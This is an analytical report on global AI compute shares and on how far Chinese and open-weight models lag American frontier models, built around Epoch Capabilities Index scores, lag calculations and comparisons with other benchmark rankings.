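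Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow about 1.7-fold, reaching 141,000 H100e in early 2028, and the VNET site to grow roughly threefold, reaching 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027. But the American sites are expanding too.

### Huawei's output

How many more chips China gets will depend partly on Huawei, its leading AI chip designer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are much slower, its output comes to 880,000 H100 equivalents, a little under 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million.

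The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before US controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, about 430,000 use stockpiled memory or memory smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 use newly smuggled memory. Another 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and the remaining 750,000 use a slower type of memory that Chinese factories can already make in quantity.

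If Huawei has only Chinese HBM from then on, Epoch AI projects that it will produce about 1 million H100e in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. The 4 per cent figure for 2026 is not comparable, because it includes output using all kinds of memory. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would rise from about 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to roughly 1 per cent in 2028.

Epoch AI splits Nvidia's compute lead over Huawei into two factors, the supply of usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the compute obtained from each gigabyte of it. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte, so the overall gap is about 200-fold. By 2028 the memory ratio falls to 11, but the compute-per-gigabyte ratio rises to 9, so the gap is still about 100-fold. Better access to memory would help Huawei, but its slower chips would get less compute from each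 gigabyte than Nvidia's.

If Huawei smuggled ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as it could get from Chinese factories, its 2028 output would rise to 11 per cent of Nvidia's, though Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, which is only 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

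Other forecasters expect a similar gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts Huawei's output at 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Feith, of the Hudson Institute, cites an Institute for Progress estimate of 1 to 2 per cent of all American production in 2026, not just Nvidia's.

### China's share in 2031

Europe 2031 projects that China's share of the world's AI compute will rise from about 11 per cent to 15 per cent by 2031, even though Huawei may fall further behind Nvidia. This apparent contradiction is partly due to the unit, because the projection measures compute in gigawatts. If Chinese chips continue to deliver about 40 per cent as much compute per watt as other chips, as the current shares imply, 15 per cent of the gigawatts would be about 7 per cent of the H100e. China has about 5 per cent of the H100e today, so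 its share would rise by about 2 percentage points on that measure, compared with about 4 in gigawatts.

Huawei's output counts only one company's new chips, whereas China's share of AI compute depends on its whole stock, including imports and chips from other Chinese designers such as Cambricon. The Institute for Progress expects American designs to provide about 65 per cent of the compute available to China in 2027. On that forecast, even a precise estimate of Huawei's production would leave out most of China's supply.

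China's imports of AI chips depend on both the US and Chinese governments. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that a US rule from January 2026 could allow up to one million Nvidia H200 chips into China. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so one million would nearly double China's legal stock of 1.1 million H100e. But according to Hindustan Times, China has effectively blocked these imports to encourage companies to use domestic chips, and many H200s are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong.

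The forecasts also cover different periods. Epoch AI's domestic-memory projection ends in 2028, before most of the planned growth in Chinese memory production. Europe 2031 assumes that shortages in the chip supply chain will slow the growth of world AI capacity from 2.2-fold a year now to 25 per cent a year by 2031. Slower growth elsewhere would make it easier for a country that expands late to gain share.

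Even so, China would need a lot of chips to reach 15 per cent. Europe 2031 forecasts about 370 gigawatts worldwide in 2031, so China's share would be about 56 gigawatts, or about 27 million H100e at Horinger's efficiency. To get that many, China would need something close to Epoch AI's optimistic memory scenario, or very large imports.

In the short run, China's share looks more likely to fall. The Institute for Progress forecasts, according to ServerNews, that the compute available to China will grow 1.9-fold, from 4.6 million H100e in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold in 2027, as recent sales suggest, China's share would shrink by about a quarter. The forecast includes growth in rented compute from 1 million to 2.8 million H100e, which the new US rule could prevent. Without that growth, China's share would shrink by about 40 per cent.

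### Europe, the Gulf and other regions

Europe 2031 estimates Europe's current share of AI compute at about 5 per cent, down from 6 or 7 per cent in early 2025. It adds up existing and announced data centres and projects that European capacity will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031. Europe's share would peak at 8 per cent in 2028, then fall to slightly over 5 per cent as other regions expand faster. France would have 37 per cent of the European total, and Norway and Germany 9 per cent each. In an alternative scenario with a much more ambitious European policy, Europe's share would reach 15 per cent, with most of the gain coming from the United States' share.

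In the main projection, countries other than the United States and China reach a combined share of about 11 per cent of the world total, or about 41 gigawatts. Their largest announced projects total almost 24 gigawatts, including 5 in the United Arab Emirates, 5 in India, 4 in South Korea and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia. The rest would have to come from many smaller or unannounced sites, and some of the announced projects may never open.

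The United States would keep a little under 70 per cent of AI compute. If Europe and the rest of the world each counted as a single country, the effective number of countries in 2031 would be just under 2.

New capacity in a country doesn't necessarily give its developers more compute. Epoch AI's cluster database lists the Emirati company G42 and American companies as the users of the planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI as the user of a 1-gigawatt part of it. The campus would raise the Emirates' share of compute by location, but much of that compute could go to developers that already lead. The database lists Mistral AI as the user of a planned 1-gigawatt site in France with space for about 500,000 chips, so that site could do more to add a competitor near the frontier.

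## Measuring how many months followers lag

The lag in months directly measures how far China's best models are behind the American ones, which can't be worked out from China's share of the world's AI compute (5 to 14 per cent, depending on what one counts). The main published series calculate the lag from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### One scale for many benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which a model scores between 0 and 100 per cent. Not all models are tested on the same benchmarks, so a simple average would favour those tested mostly on easy ones. The index instead uses a method set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and benchmarks on the same scale. The method resembles item response theory, which is used in educational testing to compare students who sat different exams.

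The index assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

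| Expected score | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a capability of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Model with a capability of 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Model with a capability of 150 | 59% | 72% |

Reading the table in reverse lets us compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks. If one model scores 59 per cent on WeirdML and another scores 25 per cent on ARC-AGI, their capabilities are about 150 and 140, so the first is about 10 points ahead. Near the middle of the range, an error of 5 percentage points in the score would move the capability estimate by about 2.5 points on WeirdML but only 1 point on ARC-AGI. A benchmark whose scores rise steeply with capability therefore gives more precise estimates, but only for models close to its difficulty, because models far above or below that level all score nearly 100 or nearly 0 per cent.

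The difficulties and slopes come from the same data. Many AI models have been tested on several benchmarks, and these overlaps show which benchmarks are harder. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together with a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each. It publishes the average as each AI model's score, with a 90 per cent interval. The calculation uses only benchmark results, not release dates or training compute. An AI model needs at least four results between 10 and 90 per cent to get a score.

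Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that a new result for one model can slightly change the scores of others, because everything in the index is estimated together. A calculated lag can therefore differ between editions of the index published a few months apart.

### The two anchors

The raw scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI stretches and shifts it until Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150:

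ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

A score of 150 is meaningful only in its difference from other scores. The current method assigns no uncertainty to the two anchor models, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

Small differences in score are often noise. Epoch AI's October 2025 edition scored each setting of a model separately. It gave GPT-5 a score of 150 at medium reasoning effort and 148.5 at high effort, although more reasoning should help. The uncertainty can also be larger for the newest leading models. In September 2026, Epoch AI's interval for Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring model at the time, was 6.4 points wide, compared with 2.3 points for GPT-5.1.

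New benchmarks will have to replace those on which the best models approach 100 per cent. A reader of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* asked how the scale would handle this change, and the reply was a rough plan to keep the same two anchors. A deeper objection is that capability may not lie on a single scale. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, and fits a version with four separate skills. A follower could be close to the leader in one skill and far behind in another, which a single score would hide.

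### Points and months

The gap in points is the leader's score minus the follower's on a given date. The lag in months fixes the score instead of the date. For a capability level c,

lag(c) = date the follower first reached c − date the leader first reached c

If the leader improves at a steady speed, the two are related by

gap in points = points gained per year × lag in years

Epoch AI found that the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A follower that stays seven months behind trails by 3.5 points at the slower speed and 8.2 points at the faster one. A growing gap in points therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the follower is taking longer to catch up.

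The lag in months is needed to predict when a dangerous capability will spread. Points are better for comparing what two countries' best models can do today, although they are hard to interpret. According to the FAQ, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the METR time horizon when Epoch AI launched the index. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model can complete half the time. At that rate, a model 8 points behind could handle tasks about a third as long.

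### A worked example

Alibaba released Qwen3-235B-Thinking on 25 July 2025. In Epoch AI's published comparison of American and Chinese models, it scores 145.3, with an interval of 141.9 to 148.4. The first American model to score at least that high was OpenAI's o3, which was released on 16 April 2025 and scores 146.8. The lag was therefore 100 days, or 3.3 months.

The interval makes this figure much less certain. The next table repeats the calculation for its two ends.

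| Score assumed for Qwen3 | First American model to reach it | Released | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 141.9 | o1 (142.3) | 17 December 2024 | 7.2 months |
| 145.3 | o3 (146.8) | 16 April 2025 | 3.3 months |
| 148.4 | None by 25 July 2025 | – | 0 |

If Qwen3's true score were at the top of its interval, it would have been the best model in the world for 13 days, until GPT-5 came out. The table also treats the American scores as exact, although o3's interval runs from 144.5 to 148.8. The lag estimated for a single model can easily be wrong by several months, so averages over many models are more informative.

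Epoch AI gives four months as the smallest gap between the two countries since 2023, longer than the 3.3 months calculated here. The difference probably comes from the starting date. No American model scored exactly 145.3, Qwen3's score, because the American record jumped from 144.0 to 146.8 when o3 came out. Qwen3 had matched the previous record holder, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out on 25 March 2025. Counting from that date gives 122 days, or 4.0 months.

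DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025 with a score of 139.3, is also evidence for the earlier starting date. It beat OpenAI's o1-mini (136.4), which had led since September 2024, but not o1, which had come out 34 days before R1. Counting from o1 would make the smallest gap about one month, while counting from o1-mini makes it 4.3 months. However, the earlier starting date doesn't reproduce the whole published range, because applying it to every day would give gaps above Epoch AI's stated maximum of 14 months for part of the summer of 2024.

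### Chinese models behind American models

The full US–China series runs from 2023 to December 2025. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model released so far and calculates how long ago the leading American model was at the same level or below. It treats scores within 1 point as equal. The gap averages seven months and ranges from four to 14. American developers built every model that held the record during this period.

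The longest gap was 14 months, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2024, when DeepSeek-V2 became the first Chinese model to match it. At the end of the series, no Chinese model had passed o3.

Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026 extend the series under the same one-point rule. Between January and August 2026, the Chinese lag averaged 7.3 months counting from the release of the last American leader matched, or 6.0 months counting from the release of the next, better one. Both figures are close to the earlier average.

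The lag varied a lot within those eight months. It grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, then drops. Measured from the release of the most recent leading model that a Chinese model had matched, the lag was 7.9 months on 15 July 2026. The next day the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3, and the lag fell to 5.3 months. By 1 September it had risen to 6.8 months, because no Chinese model had beaten Kimi K3. Any figure for the current lag therefore depends heavily on whether a follower has just released a better model.

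Kimi K3's lag is also uncertain. It was released 4.4 months after the first American model to reach its score. But the interval for that score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, and the lag would be 7.1 months at the low end and 2.8 months at the high end.

### Open-weight models behind closed models

Epoch AI has published two estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, and they use different methods.

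The earlier estimate covers January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch AI drew one line for the best score overall and another for the best open-weight score, then averaged the number of months between them at every score both had reached. This gave a lag of 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3, which Epoch AI reports as three months in its headline. The average gap in score was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The lag closed for a time in 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was about level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been released a month earlier.

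The later estimate covers 1 January to 28 May 2026. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11. It calculated the lag for each day and averaged the results, which gives every day equal weight. The earlier method gives equal weight to every level of the index, so the change of method may explain part of the increase from three months to four.

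Both estimates use a generous definition of catching up. In the 2026 version, Epoch AI refitted the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5 per cent of these resamples, so it can count even if the leader's score is still higher. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the average lag from four months to six.

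For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, nearly 2 points below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier. The two models' intervals overlap so much that Kimi K2.6 probably counts as caught up with Gemini 3 Pro under the 5 per cent rule. Under the strict rule, it had caught up only as far as GPT-5 Pro, which was released more than six months before it.

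The 8-point gap supports the estimate of six months over the estimate of four. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes 6.9 months to advance 8 points.

The 5 per cent rule also favours models with poorly measured scores, because a wide interval makes it easier to beat a leader in a few resamples. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which isn't in the series because it isn't open-weight, shows how large the effect could be. In the September 2026 scores it has 143.8 points, with an interval that extends to 157.8. It would beat GPT-5, which is fixed at 150, in more than 5 per cent of resamples, so the rule would count it as having caught up in seven weeks.

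Epoch AI gives two other reasons why its estimate may understate the lag. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. And the leading closed developers don't always release their best models, so the true frontier may be ahead of the measured one.

### Why seven months and four months are compatible

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and most of the leading closed ones are American. Epoch AI says the US–China gap closely resembles the gap between open and closed models. Yet its published averages are seven months for the US–China gap and three or four months for the open–closed gap.

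Part of the difference comes from which models count as followers. Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight but American, so they can shorten the open-weight lag without affecting the Chinese one. This mattered most in 2024. When Llama 3.1-405B matched a leading model that was a month old, the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, was still only about as capable as GPT-4 had been in March 2023. Conversely, closed Chinese models can shorten the Chinese lag but not the open-weight one. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, available only through a hosted service, did this in spring 2026, when it held the Chinese record for a week.

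The definition of catching up matters more for the 2026 figures. Comparing scores directly gives a Chinese lag of six to eight months from January to late May 2026, depending on the starting date. The open-weight lag over the same period was six months under that comparison's own strict rule. Most of the apparent difference between four months and seven therefore disappears when both comparisons use similar rules.

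The two series still can't replace each other for questions about concentration. The Chinese lag measures how far a second country is from being able to build frontier systems. The open-weight lag measures how soon anyone with enough chips can run a model of a given capability, wherever it was built. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, the open-weight lag could grow even while China was catching up.

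### Leaders that nobody has matched yet

A lag is known only once a follower has caught up, so an average that leaves out the levels no follower has reached may leave out the longest lags. The next table uses the September 2026 scores to show how long China took to match each leading American model. It leaves out o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, which raised the record by less than half a point.

| American leader | Released | First Chinese model with at least the same score | Lag in months |
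|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | GLM-5.1, 7 April 2026 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max, 19 May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None by 1 September 2026 | At least 5.9 |
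| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | None by 1 September 2026 | At least 4.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | None by 1 September 2026 | At least 2.8 |

Averaging only completed lags can make the lag look too short. Of the four leaders released in 2026, China had matched only GPT-5.3 Codex, so the average for that year would be 5.3 months, lower than in 2025. GPT-5.4 Pro had already gone unmatched for longer than that. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a survival study. They record those patients as having survived "at least" so many months, because dropping them would make survival look shorter than it is.

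The bias doesn't explain the fall in the first five rows, from 9.4 months to 5.3, since China has matched all of those leaders. That fall suggests Chinese developers were catching up faster. But it is based on only four Chinese releases, and two of the five lags end with Kimi K3. If Kimi K3's true score were at the bottom of its interval, it would not have matched either GPT-5.2 Pro or GPT-5.3 Codex.

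The earlier open-weight estimate is more exposed to this bias, because it averages only over scores that both the leaders and the open-weight models had reached. In October 2025 the best open-weight model with a score was DeepSeek-R1's May 2025 version, at 139.6, while GPT-5 was at 150, so the average lag excluded the leaders' last 10 points of progress. By the middle of that month, o3 had led every scored open-weight model for six months, much longer than the average lag of 3.5 months.

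Slow testing causes an error in the other direction. Epoch AI warned that the gap in October 2025 probably looked larger than it was, because several strong open-weight models did not yet have enough benchmark results for a score. One of them, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, is almost 3 points above the May 2025 version of R1 in the September 2026 scores.

Calculating the lag for every day, as in the US–China series, reduces the bias because it counts time spent waiting for a match as that time passes. But this method reacts slowly when a leader pulls ahead. On 5 March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro increased the gap between the best American and Chinese models from 8.0 to 10.3 points. The lag in months didn't change that day, because it depends only on how long ago the United States passed the level of China's best model. Similarly, a large American advance after 1 September 2026 would widen the gap in points immediately,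 but it would lengthen the lag only if Chinese developers then took longer than usual to match it.

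## How many developers are close to the leader

China's lag of about seven months is the lag of its best developer, so it doesn't show whether one Chinese company is that close to the leader or several are. Counting the developers close to the leader requires a separate lag for each one.

The following table compares each developer's highest-scoring model with the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, using Epoch AI's index scores as of 1 September 2026. It converts each gap to months at 14 points a year, the frontier's recent rate of improvement. The table stops at Mistral AI because developers further down, such as Microsoft and Amazon, have no scored models from 2025 or 2026.

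| Developer | Country | Best model | Released in 2026 | Score | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 August | 156.4 | 5.2 |
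| xAI | United States | Grok 4.6 | 12 August | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 13 August | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | China | GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 152.0 | 9.0 |
| Thinking Machines | United States | Inkling-Small | 15 July | 150.2 | 10.6 |
| MiniMax | China | MiniMax-M3 | 1 June | 147.8 | 12.6 |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 4 June | 143.1 | 16.6 |
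| Mistral AI | France | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 28 April | 142.5 | 17.1 |

The number of developers near the frontier, including the leader, depends on how long a lag one allows. The last column of the next table gives the lowest and highest possible totals if each follower's true score could be anywhere in its 90 per cent interval and Claude Fable 5's score is exact.

| Maximum lag | American developers | Chinese developers | Total | Possible range |
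|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1–4 |
| 6 months | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2–8 |
| 12 months | 6 | 4 | 10 | 9–11 |

The number of developers counted as close to the leader is least certain when the maximum lag is set at around six months. The count rises from two at four months to eight at seven months, because six developers are between 4.4 and 6.3 months behind. Their scores span only 2.2 points, which is less than the width of the uncertainty interval for any one of them.

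Small changes in method also move developers across the six-month line. If the frontier advanced by 15 points a year instead of 14, DeepSeek and Meta would be within six months and the total would be eight. Using release dates instead of points would lower the total to five, because a leading model first reached xAI's score 6.8 months before 1 September. New editions of the index can also change a model's score. Meta's first Muse Spark model scored 154.6 in the edition Epoch AI used in July and 152.6 in the one it used in September, a difference equivalent to 1.7 months.

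Some developers may be missing from the count because Epoch AI does not score models with too few benchmark results. The September data include no model from ByteDance, which was on the mid-2025 list of developers above 10^25 FLOP. Unreleased models are also missing. Google's lag also depends on which model sizes it has released. Its best score comes from the Flash line of smaller models, while its latest scored Pro model, from February, scored 2.5 points lower.

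Only six of the ten developers within 12 months of the leader (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Z.ai) were also among the 12 that had passed 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. The two counts are a year apart, which explains some of the difference, but DeepSeek's case suggests that a developer can get within a year of the leader using less compute than that. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, though this estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten. The model's score was 10.7 months behind the leader's at the time.

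### The count on earlier dates

The same calculation for earlier dates, still using the September 2026 scores, gives the following totals.

| Date | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | 2 (OpenAI, xAI) | 5 | 7 |
| 31 December 2025 | 2 (OpenAI, Google) | 3 | 8 |
| 1 August 2026 | 2 (Anthropic, OpenAI) | 3 | 10 |
| 1 September 2026 | 2 (Anthropic, OpenAI) | 6 | 10 |

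The number of developers within 12 months of the leader grew by three over the year. Meta returned to the group, and Z.ai and Thinking Machines joined it. The latter two had no scored models in September 2025, so some of the growth may be because more developers now have scored models.

The number of developers within six months of the leader is much less stable. It doubled in August 2026 because Google, Alibaba and xAI released better models within two weeks of each other while the record did not change.

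The three-month count was two on all four dates. OpenAI was always one of the two, but the other changed from xAI to Google to Anthropic.

### Who has held the lead

GPT-4 held the highest score on the index for 352 days from its release on 14 March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then to June 2026, including Claude 3 Opus. These models led for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

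Seven weeks is a short lead, but the next leading model often came from the same company. The September scores show 17 new leaders since GPT-4. OpenAI replaced its own model in eight cases, and in the other nine the lead passed between companies, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. From when GPT-4 lost the lead until 1 September 2026, OpenAI led for about 73 per cent of the time, Anthropic for 23 per cent and Google for 4 per cent. Treating these percentages as shares gives an effective number of 1.7 leading developers.

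Some changes of leader depend on score differences too small to be reliable. Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score as a new record, and says that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. Even the end of GPT-4's year-long lead is uncertain, because Claude 3 Opus beat it by 0.3 points and the interval around GPT-4's score is more than 9 points wide.

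In the summer of 2026, the order of the top two models changed twice because their estimated scores shifted between editions of the index. In June, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro, 161 points to 160. In the edition Epoch AI used for its July analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 0.3 points. By September, Claude Fable 5 was ahead again, by 0.8 points.

### xAI, Meta and Mistral AI

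xAI has moved in and out of the six-month group several times. In July 2025, Grok 4 came within 0.6 points of the record. xAI then went seven months without a higher-scoring model, and by December, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, it was more than six months behind. Grok 4.20 brought it back into the group in February 2026. It dropped out again in April with the release of GPT-5.5 Pro, and returned in August with Grok 4.6, three months after agreeing to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

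Meta fell much further behind and recovered more suddenly. In July 2024, its Llama 3.1-405B was 1 point below the leader. Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, was 11.6 points below, or about ten months behind, and Meta then had no new scored model for a year. Its lag had reached 22 months by early April 2026, when it released Muse Spark. That model scored 19.5 points higher than Maverick and cut the lag to five months, but two weeks later GPT-5.5 Pro put Meta outside the six-month group again.

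At the end of 2025, Meta's AI laboratory had about 1 million H100-equivalents (H100e) of computing power, but its best scored model was 19 months behind the leader. A count of developers close to the leader based on released models would have excluded Meta just over three months before it returned to that group. Its chip holdings were a better sign that it could still compete, though they did not indicate when it would have a better model.

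Mistral AI has kept improving, but more slowly than the leading developers. In July 2024, its Mistral Large 2 reached a score that a leading model had first reached 3.5 months earlier. By April 2026, Mistral's best score had risen by 15 points, while the record had risen by almost 32. Its newest scored model, Mistral Medium 3.5, only matched a level that OpenAI's o1 had passed 16 months earlier.

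A newcomer can still enter the 12-month group, as Thinking Machines did in July 2026. Its first two models in the index, both released that month, scored 150.2 and 148.7, and either score alone would have qualified it.

### The Artificial Analysis ranking

OpenAI and Anthropic also shared the lead on a second index in September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave 53 points each to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on its Intelligence Index. Both models are newer than those in Epoch AI's September table. The Intelligence Index combines tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, and its points are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

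Scores from different versions of the Intelligence Index are not comparable either. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* describes three versions that appeared within about a week. Fable 5.1 led Astra 66 to 61 on version 4.1.1 and 57 to 55 on version 4.2, and the two were tied on version 4.3.

The models were the same, but the tests had changed. Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond, where the best models' scores had stopped rising, and version 4.3 added tests of command-line work and workflow automation. Artificial Analysis also increased the share of secret test material from 20 per cent in version 4.1 to 45 per cent in version 4.3, so that models would gain less from memorised answers.

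Combining scores from different versions would be misleading. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 in June, but only 50 on version 4.3. It lists GPT-6 Astra at 57 on the model's own page, so the scale has apparently changed again since the tie at 53.

On version 4.3 alone, the highest-scoring model TRT Haber lists from any other developer is Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, at 48. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash leads the open-weight models at 42. All four of these developers are also within 12 months of the leader on Epoch AI's index.

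Meta does better on the Intelligence Index than on Epoch AI's index. Muse Spark 1.3 is 1 point above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index, while Muse Spark 1.2 is 5.9 points below it on Epoch AI's. The newer version of Muse Spark may account for some of the difference.

The two indexes also gave different figures for Anthropic's lead in June. Artificial Analysis put Claude Fable 5 about 5 points ahead of GPT-5.5, the best model it scored from another developer. Epoch AI also scored the stronger GPT-5.5 Pro, and so found a gap of only about 1 point. How far a developer appears to be behind the leader can therefore depend on whether an index includes that developer's most expensive model.

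By November 2026, Google had probably rejoined the three-month group. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to lead the Intelligence Index with 65 points. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Google's model was still ahead on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, with 53.9 per cent, compared with 51.4 for Fable 5.2 and 41.4 for GPT-6 Astra.

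OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and claims it beat Anthropic's Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. But OpenAI's score covered all 122 tasks, while Anthropic's covered only 113, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

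## Why different tests give different gaps

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, China's best model has trailed the best American one by about seven months on average. Other evaluators' figures for 2026 range from almost no gap to eight months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put the best American model only 39 points, or 2.7 per cent, ahead of the best Chinese one in March on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Chinese model comparable to an American one released six months earlier.

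*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, put the same two Chinese models four to seven months behind, but only on cybersecurity tasks. In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that measured the gap as a percentage instead of in months.

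| Estimate | Chinese model | Tests | Scoring | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, March 2026 | Best on Arena | Users' own questions | Votes between two answers | 39 points |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | Odds of solving a task | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Nine benchmarks in four fields | Odds of solving a task | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
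| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 cyber tasks and simulated networks | Success rate and steps completed | 4–7 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | LiveBench | Benchmark score | 3 per cent |

### Votes between two answers

Arena's ratings work like chess ratings. The expected share of votes for the higher-rated model is

share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

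With a gap of 39 points, the best American model would have won about 56 of 100 votes against the best Chinese model in March.

Voting makes differences in capability look smaller because many questions are easy for both models. Suppose two models answer 80 per cent of questions equally well, so voters split evenly on those, and the stronger model wins every vote on the 20 per cent that are hard. It gets 60 per cent of all votes, a lead of only about 70 Elo points.

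*Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Arena's ratings for 12 to 18 October. Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 1,525 points, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had 1,488. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and Claude Fable 5, released in June, both had 1,504, although Fable 5 topped Epoch AI's index when it came out. If voters rate a February model and a June model equally, their votes are a poor way to measure a lag of a few months.

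Arena also ranks the models in a different order than tests do. No OpenAI model made Arena's overall top ten that week. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second on its Intelligence Index with 57 points and gave Gemini 4 Argon 50.

Even on Arena, the gap depends on what people ask for. Kimi K3 was 22 points behind the leader on the coding list, which is within the margins of error, but 159 points behind on the list for front-end development (building the visible part of websites). At 159 points behind, it would have lost about 71 per cent of votes against the leader.

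### Easy tests and hard tests

CAISI's method resembles the one behind Epoch AI's index, but it uses the same slope for every task and gives each field equal weight.

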